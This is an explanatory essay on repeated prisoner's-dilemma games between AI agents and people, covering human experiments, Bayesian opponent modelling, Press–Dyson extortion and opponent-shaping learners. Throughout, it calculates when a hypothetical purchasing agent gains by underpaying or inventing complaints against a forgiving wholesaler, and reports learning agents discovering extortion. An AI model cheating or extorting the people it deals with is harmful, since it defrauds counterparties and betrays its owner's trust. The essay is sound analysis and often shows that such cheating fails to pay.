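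People may also calculate more carefully when they think the machine they are playing is calculating too. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) paired people with algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised profit. Game theory's threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), participants knew that their robot partner played grim trigger, which means it would cooperate until they defected and then defect for the rest of the game. They cooperated more in the first round when the game was more likely to continue. Some still defected after cooperating, perhaps because they thought the game was about to end.

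The date of the experiments could also matter. Karpus and colleagues published their results the year before ChatGPT appeared, whereas the participants in Lancaster and Birmingham had probably used chatbots many times. But familiarity has not removed the penalty altogether. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested 3,552 people and found less trust and cooperation when generative AI made the partner's decision. Atella-Suri and Kube's results are from 2026.

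Anwar and Georgalos did not study pairs of humans who could not chat, so their experiment cannot show whether chat removed a machine penalty or whether these participants would have treated GPT-5.2 as well as a human even without chat. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people who could not communicate cooperated with one another in 26% of rounds, compared with 49% towards GPT-5.2 in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because in the earlier experiment one action in ten was switched to its opposite, which makes cooperation riskier.

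### What exploitation and forgiveness mean for the agent

An agent has a reason to retaliate against people who exploit machines. Against a wholesaler who always defects, an agent that plays tit-for-tat can expect 68 points, while one that always pays in full earns nothing. If the wholesaler plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger instead, neither side ever defects, so the agent's readiness to retaliate doesn't lower its score.

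GPT-5.2 behaved much like this. Without chat, it punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The model did not remember earlier games, so the increase probably came from people learning that they did not gain by defecting. Retaliation may not explain all of the increase, since people also learn to cooperate with human partners as they gain experience.

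The risk that people will exploit the agent is a weaker reason for it to defect first. Without chat, between 50% and 65% of people cooperated in the first round, depending on the game. An agent that defected in that round to protect itself would have provoked many partners who were willing to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues warn that a similar problem could develop more slowly, as machines that learn from their own dealings with people come to predict less cooperation and so cooperate less themselves.

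The agent has a different reason to defect against people who never retaliate, because it loses nothing later by cheating them. How much it could gain by acting on the estimated shares depends on how well it can recognise these people and how much it loses when it is wrong. The shares might also change. The participants who seemed willing to forgive GPT-5.2 may have stopped watching for betrayal because it hardly ever defected first. A wholesaler who discovers a run of invented complaints has a reason to start checking new ones.

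## When a model of the other player makes defection pay

An agent that wants only points and may be dealing with someone who never retaliates has to weigh what it could gain by defecting against what it would lose if it had misjudged its partner. To do this, it can start with a *prior*, a probability for each type of partner it might be facing. It then updates those probabilities as it watches the partner act, calculates what each of its own plans would earn on average, and follows the plan that earns the most.

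### From a prior to an action

Suppose the purchasing agent takes on a new wholesaler. From experience with other suppliers, it thinks there is a 36% chance that the wholesaler always cooperates, a 54% chance that it plays tit-for-tat, and a 10% chance that it always defects. In week 1 the agent pays in full and the goods are fresh. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance that a wholesaler of that type would have sent fresh goods, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A wholesaler who always defects would not have sent fresh goods, so the probability of that type falls to zero. The other two rise to 40% for unconditional cooperation and 60% for tit-for-tat.

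In week 2 the goods are fresh again. Both remaining types of wholesaler would have sent fresh goods, so the probabilities stay at 40% and 60%, and even a year of prompt payment won't change them. The agent can learn how the wholesaler responds to a short payment only in a week that follows one. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 46.5% of rounds followed a defection when people couldn't chat. The share was much lower when they could chat, and they cooperated more.

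The agent could ask the wholesaler what it would do. People who chatted with GPT-5.2 once before each game asked about its strategy in about a third of their contributions, but set out a rule of their own in only about a fifth. When they could chat before every round, that share fell to 3%. A wholesaler who would never retaliate also has good reason to say it would. An accident, such as a bank error that leaves one invoice partly unpaid, might reveal more, though people may forgive an error more readily than an invented complaint. Without such an accident, the agent has to defect once to see how the wholesaler responds.

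### What a test costs

Suppose the agent underpays in week 1 and pays in full in week 2. It has to choose its week 2 payment before it sees how the wholesaler has reacted. If the goods in week 2 are fresh, the agent concludes that the wholesaler doesn't retaliate and underpays from week 3 on. If they are stale, it pays in full again in week 3. It then keeps cooperating if the wholesaler has gone back to fresh goods, and defects for good if not. With the payoffs used so far and a continuation probability of 0.8, the agent's expected totals are:

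| Agent's plan | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every week | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Defect every week | 185 | 105 | 105 |
| Test, then adapt | 179.4 | 133 | 80.5 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, the agent gains 7 extra points from the test in week 1, none in week 2, and 7 in every week after that. It can expect 3.2 weeks from week 3 onwards, so its total expected gain is 29.4 points. Against tit-for-tat, the agent gains 7 points and then loses 30 in a week that has an 80% chance of happening, for an expected net loss of 17. Against grim trigger, it loses 69.5 points, because the other player never cooperates again and the agent wastes week 3 finding that out.

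If a share u of wholesalers always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, the test earns more than steady cooperation when 179.4u + 133(1 − u) > 150, or when u is above about 37%. If the rest play grim trigger, u has to be above about 70%. But the agent would never choose the test in that case, because defecting every week earns more against both types of wholesaler, and it earns more than steady cooperation once u is above about 56%.

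Anwar and Georgalos estimated u, the share, at 40% when people chatted with the AI before every round. At that level, the test gains 1.6 points if everyone else plays tit-for-tat and loses 30 if everyone else plays grim trigger. The estimate is too rough to show whether the true share is above or below 37%. In most experiments between people, the share is far too low for a test to gain points.

If a test is worth making, the agent should make it immediately. It learns nothing about retaliation from weeks of good treatment, and waiting three weeks roughly halves the expected gain because the relationship may end first. Building trust before cheating makes sense only if a good record makes the wholesaler more tolerant, and it doesn't under any of these strategies.

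When partners are forgiving, the prospect of a longer relationship can give an agent more reason to test whether it can exploit them. If the continuation probability rises to 0.95, the share of unconditional cooperators needed to justify a test among tit-for-tat players falls from 37% to 14%. Tit-for-tat players still punish the test for only one week, while the agent can exploit an unconditional cooperator for much longer. Among grim trigger players, the punishment also lasts longer, so the share needed to justify constant defection rises from 56% to 63%.

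A test can also mislead the agent. Suppose each type slips up one week in ten and the agent initially puts the probability of unconditional cooperation at 40%. If the wholesaler sends fresh goods after a short payment, that probability rises to 86%, and if it does so a second time, to 98%. But a wholesaler that forgives one defection and stops cooperating for good at the second would also pass the test. The agent would then earn 128 points, less than the 150 it would have earned by paying in full. Had it known the wholesaler's type, it could have earned 157 by cheating once and then cooperating.

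### What better prediction is worth

Suppose that 40% of wholesalers always cooperate and the rest play grim trigger. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by cooperating with everyone, which earns 150 points per relationship. An agent that knows each wholesaler's type defects only against the unconditional cooperators and averages 0.4 × 185 + 0.6 × 150 = 164 points. The result is the same if the rest play tit-for-tat, because the agent cooperates with them from the start.

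The agent can gain from defecting even if its knowledge is imperfect. Suppose it can guess a wholesaler's type before the first order, perhaps from the wholesaler's emails, and is equally accurate with both types. If it is right less than about 66% of the time, it should ignore its guesses and cooperate with everyone. Above that, it does better to defect against those it judges unconditional. It averages 155.8 points if it is right 80% of the time and 159.9 if it is right 90% of the time. An agent could therefore keep cooperating as it got steadily better at reading people, then start to defect once its accuracy passed a threshold.

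When more wholesalers cooperate unconditionally, better prediction reduces defection. If 60% do and the rest play grim trigger, an agent that can't tell the two types apart should defect against everyone, which earns it an average of 153 points. An agent that can tell them apart cooperates with the 40% who would retaliate and averages 171.

### Best responses to partners with one round of memory

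In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2019) study what an agent should do once it knows its partner's strategy. They define theory of mind as knowing how opponents behave and adjusting to it, which is narrower than the usual meaning in psychology. The partners play memory-one strategies, which base each move only on the previous round. Because they measure the average payoff over a very long game, the opening move doesn't matter, and each player can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

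Glynatsi and Knight prove that the agent's average payoff is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in its own four probabilities. This function can have several peaks, so an agent that improves its strategy by small steps may get stuck on a low one. They also show that the best response belongs to a limited set of candidates, in which each probability is 0, 1, or a value where a small change makes no difference to the payoff.

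Against an unconditional cooperator, the best response is to defect after every result. An agent that cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation, and defects after any other result, does equally well in the long run because it soon defects and then never cooperates again.

Their formula also covers partners who forgive only some of the time. Let f be the chance that the wholesaler cooperates the week after the agent alone has defected, and r the chance that it cooperates after both have defected. Against an agent that always defects, the wholesaler cooperates in a share x = r/(1 − f + r) of weeks. With the payoffs of the weekly order, the agent then averages 17 + 20x points a week. This exceeds the 30 points from mutual cooperation only if x is above 65%. A wholesaler with f and r both at 50% forgives far more than tit-for-tat does, but an agent that always defected against it would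 still average only 27 points. The agent might do better by defecting less often, so it has to compare all the candidate strategies.

Glynatsi and Knight then looked for the single strategy that earns the most on average against two different opponents. Across 1,000 random pairs of opponents, the best response was often not extortionate. In another 152 pairs, they compared the best memory-one strategy with one that also took account of the opponent's first two moves. The strategy with the longer memory never did worse and often did better, probably because the opening moves help it recognise which opponent it is facing and treat the two differently, as the purchasing agent does after a test. The opponents played by randomly generated probabilities and never made mistakes, so the results show that a longer memory can help, but not how much an agent would gain from it with people.

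### An agent that infers its partner's strategy

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built a language-model agent that carries out a rough version of this procedure, and tested it on Melting Pot, a collection of games for several agents. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players move around a grid collecting tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, and then meet to compare what they have. Mutual cooperation earns each player about 3 points, and mutual defection earns each about 1. A player who defects against a cooperator earns about 5, and the cooperator gets nothing.

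After each meeting, the language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) writes a plain-English hypothesis about the partner's strategy. It then uses its leading hypotheses to predict the partner's next move. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the value of the hypothesis moves 30% of the way towards that score. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to pass 0.7, the threshold above which the agent bases its plans on it. One wrong prediction takes it back below the threshold. Cross and colleagues describe this as an approximation of Bayesian inference, in which the model's general knowledge forms part of the prior.

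This scoring method can't show whether a well-treated partner would retaliate if betrayed. After four rounds of mutual cooperation, "always cooperates" and "cooperates until betrayed" would both have passed the threshold. According to the notes on Melting Pot's test partners, which Cross and colleagues reproduce, the optimal strategy is unconditional defection against a partner who typically cooperates, but cooperation against grim trigger. The notes also include a warning that an agent which tests whether its partner is exploitable can do badly, since it can't know in advance how the partner will react.

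The agent's average rewards per episode against five of the ten kinds of partner were:

| Partner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Typically cooperates | 78.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 |
| Grim trigger | 31.6 |
| Grim trigger after two defections | 27.8 |
| Typically defects | 21.9 |

Hypothetical Minds scored about the same as simpler language-model agents against most partners. Cross and colleagues think this is because all of them settled on simple rules, such as consistently defecting against partners whose behaviour never changed. The rewards fit this explanation. Defecting against a cooperator pays about 1.7 times as much as mutual cooperation, and Hypothetical Minds earned 1.5 times as much from the partner that always cooperated as from the tit-for-tat partner, with which it mostly cooperated. But the rewards are only indirect evidence that it defected, because the number of meetings in an episode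 can vary.

An agent that defects to test its partner can end up with a lower reward. All the agents struggled against grim trigger. Cross and colleagues explain that an agent has to try defecting to do well across the whole set of partners, but grim trigger does not tolerate it. Hypothetical Minds earned a reward against grim trigger that was closer to its reward against a defector than to its reward against tit-for-tat.

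With other partners, the same method led to more cooperation. Hypothetical Minds cooperated with tit-for-tat more consistently than the simpler language-model agents, which fell into cycles of retaliation and earned between 33.9 and 42.2. Some partners began by defecting but switched to tit-for-tat if the agent punished them. Hypothetical Minds defected against them at first, then cooperated once they switched.

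Melting Pot's version of rock-paper-scissors showed most clearly why a separate opponent model matters. Cross and colleagues tried a variant of the agent that judged its own strategies by their results, without a hypothesis about the opponent. It did well against opponents that adapted but struggled against those that always made the same choice, because it expected them to adapt as it did. To exploit an unconditional cooperator, an agent has to recognise that the other player will not react.

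An agent doesn't need written hypotheses to profit from a cooperative partner. OPRE, a program trained by reinforcement learning on a very large number of practice games, earned 102.5 against the steady cooperator and did better than Hypothetical Minds against eight of the ten kinds of partner. These results are from 2024, and the GPT-4 version dates from 2023. The partners were programs, and the instructions told the agent to maximise its reward over the whole episode. The experiment therefore shows how an agent with that goal can use an opponent model, but it is little evidence of what a current AI model would do to a person.

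### When selective defection stops paying

The calculations for the purchasing agent assume that it cares only about its own points. Each time it cheats an unconditional cooperator, it gains 7 points and the wholesaler loses 30. If the agent gave the wholesaler's points a quarter of the weight of its own, it would count that loss as 7.5 points, more than its gain, and would prefer to cooperate even if it were certain that the wholesaler would never retaliate.

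They also leave out any business the agent would lose if other wholesalers heard about the defection.

Finally, they assume that a wholesaler who has always cooperated will go on doing so whatever the agent does. But each week the agent underpays, the wholesaler might decide to defect from then on. If the chance of that is above about 13% a week, the agent would have earned more by paying in full from the start. To profit from defecting, the agent needs to predict how long the wholesaler will put up with being underpaid.

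## Extortion strategies and how people respond to them

Besides cooperating honestly or always defecting, an agent can use extortion, taking the larger share of the gain while leaving its partner just enough reason to keep cooperating. This kind of extortion involves no explicit threat.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player needs only one round of memory to do this. In their example, T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player's *surplus* is the amount by which its average score exceeds P, the payoff from mutual defection. The extortioner picks a number χ (the Greek letter chi), and over a long game its surplus will be χ times the partner's, whatever the partner does:

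s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P).

Here s_X is the extortioner's average score per round and s_Y is the partner's. At χ = 1 the split is even, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it. At χ = 3 the extortioner takes three quarters of the combined surplus. Press and Dyson's strategy for χ = 3 works like this:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | Change from its last action | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × partner's |
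|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from the extortioner's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so that column must also average zero, which makes the extortioner's surplus exactly three times the partner's. The partner's choices affect how often each row occurs, but not this ratio.

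If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It then averages 3.73 points a round and the partner 1.91, whereas mutual cooperation would give them 3 each. The partner can't do better by defecting, since 1.91 is the most it can get from this extortioner. If the partner always defects, both players end up with 1 point a round.

As χ increases, the extortioner's best score rises by smaller and smaller amounts. At χ = 5, the extortioner can get at most 3.94 and its partner 1.59. As χ grows without limit, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33, while the partner's falls towards 1, the same score it would get from mutual defection. Two extortioners playing each other also end up with 1 point each, because neither cooperates after mutual defection.

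Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player who sticks to a rule based only on the previous round. This is consistent with Glynatsi and Knight's finding that a longer memory helped a player facing two different opponents.

Chen and Fu (2023) point out in *Outlearning extortioners* that an extortioner is certain to score at least as much as its partner only if T + S is greater than 2P. Otherwise both players can score below P, and the same formula then puts the extortioner χ times as far below P as its partner. The weekly order narrowly meets the condition, since T + S is 37 and 2P is 34. If mutual defection gave each side 19 points instead of 17, 2P would be 38, and an extortionate agent could score less than the wholesaler.

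### Theory of mind and the ultimatum

Whether a partner gives in depends on what it thinks the extortioner will do. Press and Dyson use the term "evolutionary player" for a partner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the extortioner's score or strategy. They simulated such partners, which changed their strategies in small steps, against an extortioner with χ = 5, and the extortioner reached its maximum score in every run. They did not prove that this always happens, but they think it likely for these payoffs.

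A partner with a theory of mind, in Press and Dyson's sense, believes that the extortioner has its own strategy and can change it in response to the partner's actions. This partner has a reason to defect, because although it loses points now, the extortioner may lower χ to win back its cooperation. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. At χ = 3, the extortioner loses three points for each point the partner sacrifices.

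Press and Dyson imagine an extortioner who fixes her strategy and stops paying attention, so resisting cannot change it. Her partner earns most by giving in, even if it understands the scheme perfectly. An agent that keeps updating its model of its partner may therefore be easier to push into a fair split than one whose strategy is plainly fixed.

The partner can also commit first to what Chen and Fu call an "unbending" strategy, against which an extortioner earns most by offering an even split. Suppose the partner plays a *generous* strategy, which makes its shortfall below 3 points three times as large as the other player's. An extortioner with χ = 3 would then average 2.5 points and the partner 1.5. Reducing χ to 1 would raise the extortioner's score to 3. Dartmouth's *What Math Can Teach Us About Standing Up to Bullies* (2023) gives the example of workers whose strike wins concessions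 from a large company.

### People against extortionate programs

The theory does not predict whether people will behave like evolutionary players or hold out for a fairer split. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students in Germany play 60 rounds for money against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how many rounds there would be or what they were playing against. Two programs were extortionate, with χ set to 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They cooperated in the first round and whenever the student had just cooperated, and they sometimes cooperated after a defection. Against any of the four, a student could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

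The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs. The strong extortioner averaged €0.192 a round and the mild one €0.208, compared with €0.237 and €0.235 for the strongly and mildly generous programs. People cooperated with the extortioners in 34.2% of rounds and with the generous programs in 67.7%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. Against the strong extortioner, a person who cooperated 10% less lost €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029.

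Hilbe and colleagues see people's lower cooperation with extortioners as costly punishment, prompted by a concern for fairness. More than half of the participants said a wish for equality had affected their decisions. But people may also have been reciprocating out of habit. They cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% after it had defected, so they would have cooperated less with an extortioner even without meaning to punish it. Generous programs were probably also easier to learn to cooperate with, because once both sides were cooperating, they never defected first, while the strong extortioner defected 31% of the time.

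McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the results for the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. People began by cooperating about 31% of the time with either program. By the last three rounds, they were cooperating 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. Simulated learners whose only objective was to increase their own points learned to cooperate with both programs. The simulations could reproduce people's reluctance to cooperate fully with the extortionate program only when the learner's objective also included fairness.

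### Why extortion did better in a later experiment

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies on 256 students in China. They varied the length of the game and what participants knew. Some learned that they were playing a fixed computer program, while others heard only that they had a fixed opponent. The strategy that earned more depended on both conditions:

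| | Not told it was a program | Told it was a program |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | Generosity | No significant difference |
| **500 rounds** | Generosity | Extortion |

In the long game where people knew their opponent was a program, the extortionate strategy averaged 2.943 points a round and the generous strategy 2.263. People's cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. A long game alone was not enough to raise cooperation, which declined when people played 500 rounds against the extortioner without knowing it was a program.

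Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine, and that they need many rounds to work out a strategy that involves chance. But the informed players had also heard that the program was fixed, so they could have concluded that resisting would achieve nothing, as it would against Press and Dyson's extortioner, who leaves a fixed strategy in place. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond in the same way to a human with a fixed strategy.

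These results support extortion less than they first appear to. The extortioner earned 2.943 points, slightly less than the 3 it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. It came out ahead mainly because the generous program did so badly. People who knew they were playing a program cooperated with the generous one in only 64.5% of rounds, and its forgiving strategy left it with most of the losses. This fits Karpus and colleagues' finding that people readily exploit cooperative machines. Wang and colleagues did not test a fair program that retaliated firmly, such as tit-for-tat, so their results don't show that extortion would have beaten one.

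Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.127 points, about 4% more than mutual cooperation yields. This gain came after 440 rounds of play, which would take an agent more than eight years at one order a week.

### When people try to extort

People also attempt extortion when the rules reward it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), students played one another for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and in 35% with it.

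Becks and Milinski searched the records for players whose results fitted extortion, and found them only in games with a €10 bonus. These players' partners often defected in response, at their own expense, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Extortion was profitable only because of the bonus, without which the extortioners would have earned less than the generous players in the games that had none. A developer who rewarded an agent for beating its partners, rather than for what it earned, would give it a similar incentive.

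Players can also gain from extortion without a bonus if their partners can see their overall record. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, studied 112 students in a game that resembles trade between buyers and sellers. A buyer does best to cooperate with a seller who cooperates, but a seller gains by cheating a buyer who trusts them. Only the seller can extort, by cheating in a fixed share of rounds. Buyers still gain by cooperating as long as the seller is honest more than 25% of the time.

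The participants met a new partner in every round. Some buyers saw only what the seller had done in the previous round, while others saw how often the seller had cooperated in all earlier rounds. A buyer who sees only the last action can't tell a seller who cheats one time in four from one who always cheats. If buyers forgive a defection, sellers have a reason to cheat every time, and if buyers punish it, occasional cheating stops paying, so no equilibrium includes extortion under this condition. When buyers see the seller's overall rate of cooperation, there can be an equilibrium in which they accept a seller who is honest 75% of the time and refuse to deal fairly with anyone worse.

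The results matched the theory. Where buyers saw the full record, 10 of the 29 sellers earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. When participants instead wrote a rule for a computer to follow, 17 of the 29 earned more. None of the 27 sellers whose buyers saw only the last action earned more than mutual cooperation would have given them, in either format.

When buyers could see a seller's full record, every buyer whose strategy the researchers could identify tolerated some cheating. Most often, they required a seller to have been honest at least half the time. About a fifth accepted sellers who had been honest 25% of the time, which left these buyers no better off than mutual defection. D'Arcangelo and colleagues note that people accept such poor terms less often in the ultimatum game, and conclude that fairness mattered less here. This may be partly because partners changed,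 so a buyer who punished a seller would mostly be helping other buyers. A wholesaler who deals with the same agent every week has more to gain from resisting. Even when buyers could see the full record, the median seller earned 3.84 points when playing round by round, less than the 4 from mutual cooperation.

### Why selfish learning is unstable

Extortion depends on one player holding its strategy fixed while the other adapts. If both keep adjusting to increase their own payoffs, they usually do badly. McAvoy and colleagues simulated this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Each player began with a random one-round strategy, then repeatedly considered small changes and adopted those that would earn more against the partner's current strategy. Only about 6% of the simulated pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of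 the others settled on mutual defection.

McAvoy and colleagues then gave one of the two learners a different rule. This learner mainly adopts changes that increase the players' combined payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. Most pairs then ended in mutual cooperation, even though the other learner was still selfish. If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the fair-minded learner tries some cooperation even though this lowers its own payoff. It avoids lasting exploitation by making its cooperation depend on the partner's. Once cooperation is the selfish partner's best response, the partner learns to cooperate too.

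Both parts of the rule are necessary. A learner that optimized only for the combined payoff ended up cooperating while its partner defected, and one that optimized only for equality usually got the same low payoff as its partner.

McAvoy and colleagues simulated a population in which the more profitable learning rule became more common. Selfish learning won if the researchers compared earnings after fewer than about 20 opportunities to change strategy. After about 60, the fair-minded rule could spread from a small minority to take over the population. Selfish learning is unstable in this sense, though it survived in some other games, where selfish learners already reached the highest combined payoff.

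The selfish learners in these simulations looked for immediate improvements and did not predict how their partners would adapt. A purely selfish agent that could predict this might choose conditional cooperation. It might also choose extortion, which agents can learn through training.

### What extortion would earn from a wholesaler

Press and Dyson's formula describes the average over a very long game. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) extended the theory to games that may end after any round. Its equations imply that an agent can enforce χ = 3 in the weekly order if the continuation probability is at least about 0.73, but it must defect in the first week.

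At a continuation probability of 0.8, one such strategy underpays in week 1. If the goods were fresh, it pays in full the next week with a probability of 68%, and after a week of mutual cooperation it always pays in full. It does so with a probability of 51% after a week in which only the wholesaler cheated, and never after mutual defection. The agent can expect these totals:

| Wholesaler's strategy | Agent cooperates every week | Agent extorts | Agent defects every week |
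|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 159 | 185 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 117 | 105 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 89 | 105 |

Extortion is not the best choice in any row. Compared with steady cooperation, it gains 9 points against an unconditional cooperator and loses 33 against a tit-for-tat player. If an agent doesn't know which of the two it faces, extortion beats steady cooperation only if at least 78% of wholesalers cooperate unconditionally. Even then, the test described earlier, a single underpayment followed by a change of plan, would earn more.

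The table omits the partner for whom Press and Dyson designed extortion, one who has no fixed strategy and gradually discovers that cooperating earns more. People can learn this, but Wang and colleagues' participants took hundreds of rounds, and the average relationship here lasts five. An agent might speed up the learning by explaining its terms, but the wholesaler would then also see how unfair they were. Neither Hilbe and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues let players exchange messages, so their experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

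Extortion looks more promising in a much longer relationship if the wholesaler knows that the agent is a machine and believes that its strategy can't change. But Wang and colleagues told their informed participants only that they were playing a program. If a purchasing agent underpays, the wholesaler knows that a shop is keeping the money and may resent the shop's owner as much as if the owner had made the decision. The wholesaler may also be able to stop trading with the shop, an option that participants in these experiments didn't have.

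## Learning agents that shape how their partners learn

Extortion works on a partner who gradually learns that giving in earns more than resisting. Press and Dyson's extortioner picks a strategy and keeps to it while the partner learns this. A learning agent can do more by adjusting its own behaviour as the partner learns, and by choosing actions partly for how they will affect what the partner learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. It works best on a *naive learner*, an agent that improves its own reward while treating the other players as a fixed part of the environment.

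### Why naive learners end up defecting

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, give the naive learner's update in one line:

φ′ = φ + α · ∂V/∂φ

Here φ is the set of numbers defining the learner's strategy, such as its chance of cooperating after each possible result, and V is its expected score against the partner's present strategy. The derivative ∂V/∂φ gives the direction in which a small change of strategy would raise that score fastest, and α sets the size of the step. A naive learner can account for retaliation if the partner's present strategy includes it, but it ignores that the partner is also learning.

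Suppose the purchasing agent and the wholesaler both start by cooperating about half the time, whatever the other did the week before. If the agent cooperates in one extra week, it gives up 12 points that week (17 − 10p, with p at 50%). It gets something back only if its cooperation makes the wholesaler more likely to cooperate the week after. If that probability rises by r, the agent can expect to get back 20r points, because the wholesaler's cooperation is worth 25 points to an agent that cooperates half the time, and the chance of another week is 0.8. The agent gains overall only if r is above 0.6.

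Two learners that have just started react to each other much more weakly than that, so both learn to defect more often, which makes cooperation even less attractive. Once both defect almost every week, a learner that cooperates once loses 17 points and gains back at most 16, even if its partner plays tit-for-tat.

Language models can also learn to defect. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, as naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both ended up defecting, and each earned 1 point a round.

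### Predicting the partner's next step

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an algorithm called LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive learning step, and adjusts its own strategy to score well after that step. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, give a general version of the rule. For an agent A that predicts one step by a wholesaler W, the agent moves its strategy in the direction

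d/dφ_A V_A(φ_A, φ_W + Δφ_W), where Δφ_W = α · ∂V_W(φ_A, φ_W)/∂φ_W.

V_A and V_W are the two players' expected scores, φ_A and φ_W are their strategies, and Δφ_W is the change that the agent expects the wholesaler to make. That change depends on φ_A, because the wholesaler is learning what pays against this particular agent. By the chain rule, the direction is the sum of two terms:

∂V_A/∂φ_A + (∂V_A/∂φ_W) · (∂Δφ_W/∂φ_A)

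The first term is naive learning, except that the agent uses the wholesaler's predicted strategy instead of the current one. The second, the shaping term, multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the wholesaler's strategy by how much the agent's strategy affects that change.

The weekly order shows why this favours reciprocity. Let r now be the agent's chance of cooperating after the wholesaler cooperates, minus its chance after the wholesaler defects. If both still cooperate half the time overall, an extra week of cooperation gains the wholesaler 20r − 12 points. At r = 20%, the wholesaler loses 8 points and learns to defect more, while at r = 80% it gains 4 points and learns to cooperate more. A naive agent has no reason to raise r while the wholesaler ignores the agent's conduct, because rewarding cooperation and punishing defection wouldn't change the agent's score. A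 LOLA agent has a reason, because a higher r changes what the wholesaler learns. The shaping term therefore pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat, and does the same to a wholesaler that uses LOLA.

Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which learning programs behaved unexpectedly, reports that this surprised the researchers, who had seen independently trained agents defect continually.

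The two agents did not try to extort each other, and Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to how far ahead the agents predict. LOLA starts its forecast from the partner's actual strategy. If it predicts only a few learning steps, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is hard to extort because it is also trying to shape the agent. If it predicts many steps, the simulated partner becomes a naive learner that is easy to extort but does not resemble the real partner. Both agents then try to extort each other, and both score badly. An agent can therefore lose cooperation by overestimating how much its partner will adapt.

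Meulemans and colleagues fixed the strategy of one of these far-sighted agents, which predicted 20 steps, and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which confirmed that the far-sighted agents had learned extortion.

LOLA requires the partner's strategy, payoffs and learning rule, or estimates of them. A purchasing agent would have at best a rough estimate of how a wholesaler learns.

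### Learning to shape by trial and error

Later methods use trial and error to find out how a partner learns. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, treats a series of games as one long game in which the partner updates its strategy between games. An outer program chooses the strategy that an inner program will play, and the outer program is rewarded for the total over the series. It can therefore learn to accept a poor result in an early game if this makes the partner easier to deal with later. Dharna and colleagues write that M-FOS agents discovered extortion on their own, about a decade after Press and Dyson described it.

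Meulemans and colleagues combined the two programs into a single network with a memory of earlier games. They also corrected how the agent credits its actions. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of parallel games, so any single action has little effect on what it learns. But the updated learner then plays in every game of the next batch. Their method, *learning-aware policy gradients*, credits an action with the later rewards from all of those games. When they trained agents with the M-FOS rule on the same kind of network, the agents gave too much weight to the current game and defected from the beginning.

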